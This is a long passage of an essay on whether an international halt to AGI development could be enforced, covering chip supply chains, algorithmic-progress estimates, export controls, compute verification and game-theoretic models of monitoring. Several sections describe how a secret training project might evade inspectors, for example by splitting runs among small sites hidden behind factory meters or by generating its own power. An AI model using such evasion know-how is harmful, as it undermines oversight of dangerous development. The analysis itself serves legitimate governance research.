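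Yudkowsky did not deny that public hostility had slowed the field, and it has probably done so by much more than three months. Eight years have passed since He's announcement without another known birth. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because the damage Egli found in 2020 would have deterred any careful doctor. But with public money, researchers might have found and fixed such problems sooner. It seems likely that hostility delayed the field by several years, though nobody can measure the delay.

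People who want to halt AGI may regret part of the delay in germline editing. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people made more intelligent by biotechnology will help end such a halt. If this is done by editing embryos, governments would have to keep the ban on AGI in force for decades while relaxing the one on germline editing, but the public may fear both technologies alike.

### Why this says little about AGI

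Grace includes the genetic modification of humans among her examples of restraint, but countries have so far lost very little by forgoing it. The first uses would protect a few children from diseases that screening can usually prevent. Even a programme that produced unusually able people would not benefit a government for about a generation, long after most of today's leaders had left office. Embryo editing also offers no military advantage that a rival would have to match, so a country can wait and copy the method if it works elsewhere.

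AI developers can sell an improved model within months, and governments fear that a rival's lead in AI could decide a war. The germline ban has never faced such commercial or military pressure, so its survival is weak evidence that a ban on AGI would survive.

A ban can hold because it is easy to enforce or because demand is low. Embryo editing is cheap, easy to hide and subject to many different governments, so by Sandberg's criteria a ban on it should fail. The ban has mostly held anyway, apparently because few people want the product badly enough to break it. Sandberg explains the absence of human cloning in the same way. AGI is the opposite case, because demand is intense and the data centers are, for now, conspicuous. Governments that wanted to stop it could not rely on indifference and would have to control the hardware.

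## Whether holding back computer chips would hold back AGI

Dath ilan's leaders slowed hardware development, and most people who want to stop AGI on Earth also start with hardware. Anyone can copy a program or a research paper for free, but making an advanced chip requires a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars and machines that only one company sells.

### Few factories and large data centers

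Developers train the largest AI systems on specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. It prints their finest features with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory that the chips need. A few governments acting together could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to the customer. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges this considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is a different person from Matthew Barnett, who opposes a ban.)

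The chips used to train leading models are also hard to hide. Training one takes about 10,000 to 100,000 chips. With cooling, 100,000 chips draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, which makes them easy to detect through power company records and satellite images. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes legal limits on how much computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, thinks governments could enforce the limits through the few companies that make the hardware.

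### The fragility of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held so well for half a century that many people came to regard it as unstoppable. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly in 2012, that nobody knows how robust it is, because no government has seriously tried to stop it and several have subsidized it.

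Branwen found that the chip industry was concentrated and becoming more so. About 20 companies could make chips with features 130 nanometers wide, an old standard, but only five could make the newer 22-nanometer chips. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and by 2017 TSMC expected its next one to cost $20 billion. Large factories make each chip so much more cheaply that Branwen doubts a crackdown would scatter production among small workshops, the way crackdowns on illegal drugs do.

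Small accidents at these factories have had large effects. In December 2010 the voltage dipped for about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba plant that made flash memory. The plant took two days to recover, and world output for the quarter fell by 7.5 percent. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut at another memory plant led to the loss of about 16 percent of a quarter's world output.

The longest disruption began in October 2011, when floods hit the center of Thailand's hard drive industry, which made a quarter of the world's drives. Drive prices had been halving every year, but by the following March they had doubled, and Branwen estimates that the floods set the trend back two years. Branwen then predicted that prices would resume halving each year from the new level, but they fell more slowly. By August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes, less than half the 79 Branwen had predicted.

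These accidents are good evidence that a determined state could disrupt supply for a year or two, but weaker evidence that it could stop progress permanently. The flooded companies kept their knowledge and rebuilt. They were also merging at the time, which reduced the pressure to cut prices. To end Moore's law for good, governments would have to end the research or keep the factories closed.

Branwen thinks they could at least prevent secret competition. A modern chip factory can use 60 megawatts of power and miles of pipe for ultrapure water, so it is much harder to hide than a drug laboratory. But Branwen also concludes from the history of nuclear weapons that states can suppress the leading edge of a technology more easily than designs that are decades old. North Korea can build a simple bomb, though it could never double the size of its arsenal every 18 months. By the same logic, a ban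 could stop chips from improving long before it stopped people from making adequate ones.

Branwen was mainly interested in delaying whole brain emulation, which needs enormous computing power, and expected AGI written from scratch to depend more on clever software. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had proposed banning faster chips to limit the computing power available to AI itself, but later decided that nobody could restrict hardware effectively. Both wrote before developers discovered how much they could achieve by training similar programs on ever larger computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in training has been growing fivefold a year and has driven much of the recent progress. That makes chips a better target than they seemed in 2012, although it doesn't show that Berglas was wrong about how hard they are to restrict.

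### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Few people outside the nuclear industry would notice a shortage of enriched uranium, but phones, cars, hospital scanners and power stations contain billions of chips. A general freeze like dath ilan's would affect every business that expects computing to get cheaper. Branwen acknowledges that it would also hurt poor countries and that slower economic growth causes deaths.

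Governments could spare most of these uses by restricting only AI chips, since a phone's processor is of little use for training a large model. But companies have already installed millions of AI chips, which would keep working for years after the factories closed. Some would be hard to find, and Peter Barnett worries about smuggled chips that left no paper trail and chips in military data centers that no government wants foreigners to inspect. Governments that saw a ban coming might also stockpile chips. He thinks that if AI hardware spread widely enough, the spread might be effectively irreversible.

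Closing every chip factory would not remove the models that have already been trained, which is another problem with no nuclear equivalent. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the files of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

The most important difference is that physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs. Better designs have reduced that amount only by a factor of a few since 1945. The compute needed for a given AI ability may fall that much in one year.

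### How fast methods improve

Researchers call this fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance "algorithmic progress", although some of it comes from better training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading language model in 2020. Five years later, the company's small model gpt-oss-20b was trained with about the same amount of compute and did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

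In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability was falling about threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Aaron Scher, first author on MIRI's draft agreement, guesses twentyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- or fivefold, using two families of Meta's models as a reference, but its margins of error range from no improvement to tenfold.

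Ho admits that the evidence is poor. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and some tune their models to do well on the tests. Ho's own 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times lower. Still, several approaches suggest that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, and Ho doubts that this agreement is a coincidence.

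### Whether better methods need bigger computers

All of these estimates come from a period when developers were also using much more compute each year. A halt would end that growth, and methods might then improve more slowly, because developers need compute for experiments as well as for finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more compute can test more ideas.

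Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

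The researchers found much of the missing gain when they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level, so its advantage grew with scale. Developers later found a better way to divide compute between larger models and more data, which also helped large models most. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

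They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute by current standards, methods improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. If they are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions is the benefit of applying two inventions on larger and larger computers. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

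Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used a different method and found a similarly low rate, with efficiency rising 1.57-fold a year. They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the designs on the collections in various combinations, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Better text contributed about three times as much to the gain as better designs. Most of the collections were selected from the same stock of web pages, and there is a limit to how well people can filter a fixed stock.

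Both sets of experiments were very small. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and which has produced much of the progress of the last two years. A legal cap might also be far higher than 10^19 FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, and a developer at that scale would already have most of the Transformer's advantage.

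Peter Barnett, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, found evidence that a cap on compute alone would not slow research much. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute to develop, though some of these needed many chips at once for testing.

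His count treats every innovation as equally important, and it leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. However, the inventors of the most important one, the Transformer, used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Experiments of that size could not have shown them how large its advantage would become. Under a strict cap, researchers might invent something equally important without recognizing its value. They might also waste years on improvements that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, of which there are many, according to a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5.

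Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this dependence on experiments into a formula. Let A be the efficiency of current methods and E the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The yearly percentage improvement in methods is then proportional to

E^λ / A^β,

where λ and β are positive numbers. More experiments speed progress up, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. From this and the trends since 2019, they derive that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They apply the result to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Systems that succeed at half of month-long software tasks then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

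If compute stopped growing, E would stay constant while A kept rising, so methods would still improve, but each doubling would take longer than the last. This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the model assumes that only experiments limit research, so it can't be used to tell whether cleverer researchers, or more of them, could make up for the missing compute.

### How long a cap might hold

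Suppose, purely for illustration, that building AGI with current methods would take 100,000 times as much compute as the law allows for one training run. The law might allow 10^24 FLOP, for example, when AGI needs 10^29. Nobody knows the real figure. If better methods divide the requirement by g every year, then after n years the remaining gap is 100,000 / g^n. The cap stops working when the gap reaches 1, which happens when

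n = log(100,000) / log(g).

The number of years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. If methods improve threefold a year, this is 5 / 0.477, or about 10.5 years. If they improve 1.3-fold a year, it is 5 / 0.114, or about 44 years. The table also includes two other rates and a smaller gap.

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | Cap holds if the gap is 1,000 | Cap holds if the gap is 100,000 |
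|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Ho's current best guess | 3 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 15 years | 26 years |
| 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues at 10^16 FLOP | 26 years | 44 years |

Making the cap 100 times as strict would keep it effective for only about four more years if methods become three times as efficient each year.

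The calculation assumes the yearly gain never changes, which is unlikely if a cap makes research harder. Suppose methods improve threefold in the first year, but the gain, measured as a logarithm, shrinks by a tenth each year. Methods would improve 2.7-fold in the second year and 2.4-fold in the third. The total improvement could never exceed 3^10, or about 59,000-fold, so the cap would hold forever. If the gain shrank by a twentieth each year, the cap would fail after about 14.5 years. Nobody can predict the course of research precisely enough to tell which case applies.

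A cap would also work indefinitely if training AGI required some minimum amount of compute and the legal limit stayed below it. Matthew Barnett's brain-based estimate of about 10^24 FLOP is a reason to doubt that the cap in the example is low enough, since the estimate is no higher than that cap.

AI systems that do AI research could shorten all of these periods. Ho estimates about a 15 percent chance that automated research would improve methods by five orders of magnitude in a single year, which would close the entire gap in the example. Ho thinks it more likely that a shortage of compute would hold the automated researchers back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this depends on how well additional researchers can replace compute. Even a million automated researchers would help little if every idea had to wait for a large experiment. *Agreements Have a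 Clock* (2026) takes a middle position and assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. Removing 99 percent of the compute would then slow research to a tenth of its former pace.

To slow research, governments would have to cap the total compute available to each developer, not only the size of each training run. If they limited only the size of each run, a company with a million chips could still run thousands of experiments just below the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes how companies can improve a model without another large run. They can let it work longer on each problem, which takes no extra training, or fine-tune it for a new purpose with less than 1 percent of the original compute.

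### American export controls as an experiment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy is the closest thing to a test of what happens when capable developers cannot buy the best hardware, but it is an imperfect one because the rules have changed repeatedly and many chips have reached China anyway.

Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones. In late 2025, three years after the controls began, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. DeepSeek seemed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. It had trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the first version of the rules. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Peter Barnett catalogued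 in V3. He concludes that China probably has enough hardware for research on methods, and that export controls are unlikely to slow that research. He also thinks that scarcity could push researchers toward methods that save compute, which would undermine a cap.

However, nobody knows how well Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, and they might have been ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

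Some Chinese companies also got around the controls by buying chips smuggled in through other countries. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely. Other companies rented computing power from data centers abroad, so the chips never had to enter China.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by renting computing power from data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100 chips to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators must add together sites that they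 have linked to work as one. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also restricts shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there are passing chips on.

The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to measure its results. It is also the latest of several changes of direction. In January 2025 President Biden's administration issued a worldwide licensing system. Four months later President Trump's administration said it would not enforce that system, and it has only now formally repealed most of it. A chip freeze lasting decades would have to survive many such changes of government.

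Licenses do little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In an early demonstration, a distilled language model kept 97 percent of the original's ability and needed 3 percent of the compute. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 so quickly.

Distillation would threaten a worldwide freeze less than it threatens export controls. It lets followers catch up cheaply with the best existing model, but it doesn't by itself take them beyond it. Chinese companies always have something new to learn from while American ones keep building stronger models, and a halt that covered everyone would end that. Export controls may therefore make chip restrictions look less effective than they would be under a global freeze. But they may also make them look more workable, because the United States has been restricting a rival,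 and under a global freeze it would have to be as strict with its own companies.

### Freezing chips early or late

Dath ilan seems to have stopped improving its chips before it had computers like Earth's, which makes a very large difference. In 1995 the fastest supercomputer in the world performed about 170 billion operations a second. It would have taken more than seven years to repeat the experiments behind the Transformer. In one year it could perform about 5 × 10^18 operations, some 20 billion times less than the 10^29 in the example above. If people had frozen computing at that level, even starting with the methods of 2026, they would need about 22 years to close the gap if methods became three times as efficient each year, and 90 years if they became 1.3 times as efficient. The slower rate is more realistic, because they would have started with much worse methods and could hardly have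 tested any improvements.

An early freeze is also easier to enforce. In 1995 inspectors would have had no AI chips or dangerous models to track down, and no large companies depended on either. But the evidence for a freeze was weaker then, and leaders would have had to give up decades of cheaper computing because of an argument about machines that nobody knew how to build. Dath ilan's politicians accepted something similar on the word of the highest Keeper.

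A freeze that began today would stop the growth in computing power but leave the existing stock in use. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, developers get the equivalent of 15 times as much compute every year. The freeze would reduce this to three times, a slowdown of about 60 percent on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold a year, the slowdown would be only about 40 percent. Methods would probably also improve more slowly without new chips, for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues give, but researchers could still run experiments on the millions of chips they already had. A company could also train a larger model than before by gathering more of those chips in one place, so governments would have to cap training runs as well as close factories.

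Davidson's advice to freeze hardware before software still makes sense, because each year of production adds to the stock of chips inspectors would have to find. But as methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the cap and monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips. Peter Barnett expects this to become impossible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous system. He thinks a halt meant to last more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research into better methods, and the MIRI draft includes them. Inspectors would then have to track scientists as well as data centers.

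## Whether a secret project could be caught in time

Parties to an agreement use verification to check that the others comply. If governments halted AGI research, inspectors would have to discover a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to stop, while the others could still respond. Proving afterwards that somebody had cheated would be of little use. The response window is the time between when a breakout is detected and when it becomes decisive. Western governments did not learn how large Biopreparat was until 16 years after its founding, and a delay like that would probably leave no response window for AGI.

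*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of catching a secret project into three tasks: tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a supervised data center, making sure nobody uses supervised chips for forbidden work, and finding chips already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

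### Declared chips

Most AI chips would be easy to count. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the AI Futures Project's plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, they could insist on the crude but reliable step of cutting the power.

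Chips that stay in use are harder to supervise, because inspectors have to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several technical methods. The chips could keep a secure record of what they have run. This would give the most detailed picture, but a country would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed, and owners might have to replace older ones. Alternatively, devices on the cables could copy the data that passes between chips, and inspectors could compare it with what the operator declared. The strongest versions of this method need redesigned hardware.

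The simplest equipment would measure something like power use. Inspectors would rerun part of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust, and check that the declared work accounts for all the power. An operator might still write code that passes the check and does something else.

Many of these devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. A more optimistic estimate, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the equipment in the AI Futures Project's plan would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put the price at less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable approaches and argues that research now could lower the cost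 and security risks of a later agreement.

### Chips that nobody declared

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly by following sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Even if investigators missed only 1.5 percent of the total, that would leave about 300,000 chips, more than a company needs to train a leading model today.

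A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place beside a building of its size. A program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. These results apply to operators who aren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

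A developer could also evade satellite detection by splitting a training run among many small sites that periodically exchange their results. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines whether monitoring the electricity grid would reveal such a network. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. In a sample of larger commercial buildings, fewer than 1 percent had such a steady load. A careful operator would therefore hide each site behind the meter of a factory or another big customer, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to hide such a site.

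Inspectors have an advantage because finding one site exposes the network. A developer would need about 130 sites of 16 chips each to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one if they visited fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen hosts a year. American workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year. In similar detective work, BC Hydro, a Canadian power company, compared readings from different points on its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Many of them used about as much as a 16-chip site. The company cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

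The advantage is smaller for smaller training runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. If better methods let a secret project do with 10^25 FLOP what once took 10^26, the inspectors' work would increase about ninefold. That improvement would take roughly two years if efficiency tripled each year, or nine years at the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found.

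Parshall also assumes that inspectors always notice the chips when they visit the right building, that they can trust the country's electricity meters, and that the project doesn't generate its own power. Those are fair assumptions when a government is looking for a private group, but not when the government is running the project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s. The amount of work chips can do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. By upgrading its chips, a site could do about 110 times as much work with the same power supply after ten years, unless governments had stopped chips from improving.

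### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying could be ready soonest, since they need little new technology. Many people could reveal a large project. Repairs alone would need one or two full-time technicians across Parshall's 130 sites, and electricians, internet providers and the host companies' staff might notice the equipment.

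Much depends on how loyal or frightened the people inside a secret project are. None of the American scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans made them public, and they had far less to fear than an engineer in a secret military laboratory would.

Governments would need human sources most when enforcing a ban on research into better AI methods, because a satellite couldn't detect the heat from an experiment on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Some people lie well in interviews, though. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

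### Why rivals rarely let inspectors in

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals sign few arms agreements because the inspections they require can compromise a country's security. Fear of cheating does not by itself explain the rarity, since a country can prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In some disputes, no amount of inspection meets both requirements.

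Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq no longer had forbidden weapons, but inspectors could never establish that, and the doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

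A halt that shut down the largest data centers would fit this pattern, since satellites could confirm that the cooling had stopped. It would be harder to agree on letting them keep running under inspection, because inspectors would work close to a rival's methods and its models, which are easy to copy. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might leak sensitive information. Baker and colleagues want equipment that can check declared work without revealing it to the other side. If engineers can make this equipment trustworthy, rivals would have to give up much less security to be inspected, which is a good reason to develop it before anyone needs it.

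Politics may also matter more than the technical terms suggest. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty about a country's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make it possible for adversaries to reach an agreement.

### A leader and a follower

Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspections as negligible, but it is central to *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan. Gan models how long two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other in AI, would keep paying for enough monitoring.

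The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances at a speed of

a + δG.

If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches. When a is constant, it catches up after

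T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, where G₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. In Gan's scenario a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project and works backward from them, finding that diffusion must supply about 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

If both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower breaks the agreement, the more chips it has to close the gap. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, but comparing the two countries' best models during those years would not reveal the change.

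In the model, the response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan measures the window from the first day of the secret advance, so the inspectors have to discover the advance within that time.

### What deterrence costs

Gan next gives each outcome a value. A country gets 3.2 units if it advances secretly and the other never responds, 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a cheat restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 units of a race. If p is the chance of discovery within the window, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

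3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32 percent.

Suppose that monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and for this to reach 32 percent, m has to be at least 0.383/w. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring required. Each country pays 27m units for monitoring and will pay no more than the 1.5 units by which an agreement beats a race. Cooperation is possible only if

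27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5,

so the window must be at least 6.9 months. It shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the halt. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

| Change to Gan's scenario | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader, and verify it | 25.5 |
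| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Impossible from the start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Impossible from the start |

Matched safety research makes the agreement safer, so both countries value the agreement more and are less tempted to cheat. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window would have to be 13.8 months, but it is only 12 months even on the first day. The 31.8-month figure comes from the end of the planned pause, which lasts 36 months in the model. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up.

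These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and the scenario's speeds are the judgments of one group of forecasters. The model has only two countries and no false alarms. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself, although in the simulation a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes the halted leader still doesn't reach the most advanced systems first. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter test and calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

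The cost of monitoring is the most doubtful number. From the first day, it uses up more than half of each country's gain. If Rodriguez and Cox's prices are right, the equipment would cost very little compared with what two great powers would gain by avoiding a dangerous race, and cooperation could last much longer. But Gan counts only resources. If inspections also expose secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue, a government might refuse them even if the equipment were free.

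### When AI is more dangerous than the game assumes

The payoffs assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance is 80 percent, and at that risk a leader who catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race. Since the follower has nothing to fear from being caught, no amount of monitoring deters it. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it ends at month 10.4.

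Governments that shared Yudkowsky's fears would therefore need a different threat, such as his proposal to destroy unsupervised data centers. They would also be less tempted to cheat, because in Grace's suicide race a country that builds AGI first gains nothing.

Deterrence also works only on governments that weigh what they could gain and lose. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to stop them from trying to cheat, but a government that tries anyway will succeed 68 percent of the time. If one success could kill everyone, people would want much better odds. By Gan's formula, reducing the chance of success to 1 percent would take about 12 times as much monitoring. At the start of the halt, that much monitoring would cost each country about seven times what it gains from the agreement.

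### If computing power stopped growing

Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during the halt, whereas dath ilan held back chip development. *Agreements Have a Clock* does not report how the response window would change in that case, so any answer is an inference from the paper's equations.

The full model multiplies the follower's own research speed by e^(γt), where t is the number of months since the start and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. That growth comes entirely from added compute, so if compute stops growing, γ is zero and the multiplier is always 1. A secret project that begins 50 years into the halt then has the same gap to close and the same research capacity as one that begins in the first month, so the response window stops shrinking.

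With Gan's values (a = 0.0016, δ = 0.106 and G₀ = 0.058), the formula for T gives a window of about 15 months, longer than the original 12 because the follower also gains no new chips during the attempt. Since cooperation needs only 6.9 months, two countries that froze their computing power could keep cooperating indefinitely, as long as the payoffs and the cost of monitoring did not change.

Dath ilan has no rival state, so the bargaining in Gan's game doesn't apply. Its inspectors would look for hidden groups like the one in Parshall's study. The freeze would help them because a group that started a century later would have no better computers than one that started immediately.

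But a freeze on chips might not be enough. In the equation, anything that makes the follower's research more productive has the same effect as more compute. The window falls below 6.9 months once that research is between three and four times as productive. If permitted work in mathematics, neuroscience and ordinary software doubled its productivity every ten years, cooperation would end in less than 20 years. If the doubling took 50 years, cooperation would last for most of a century. To keep the window open longer than that, a society would have to restrict some of the science around AI as well as the chips.

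## Whether competence alone could keep restraint going for generations

In the later stories, dath ilan has restricted chips, researchers and whole subjects of conversation for several generations. Yudkowsky usually attributes this to its people's skill at reasoning and coordinating. But they also have no foreign rivals, and their government has the power to find and stop anyone who tries to build AGI. A real society might have one of these advantages without the others, so it matters how much each contributes.

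### The arithmetic of a permanent ban

Suppose a ban on AGI has the same chance of failing every year. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability that the ban survives a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it takes a thousand years for the probability to fall to 37 percent. If the yearly chance stays constant at any level above zero, the ban will eventually fail.

If h₁ is the chance of failure in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second, and so on, the probability that the ban lasts for ever is

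(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

As long as no single year makes failure certain, this product is above zero only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. The yearly risk therefore has to keep falling fast enough to keep that sum finite.

| Yearly chance of failure | Ban survives a century | Survives a thousand years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
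| 0.1 percent, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| Starts at 1 percent and halves after 100 years, then after 200 more, then after 400 more | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years | 58% | 49% | 49% |

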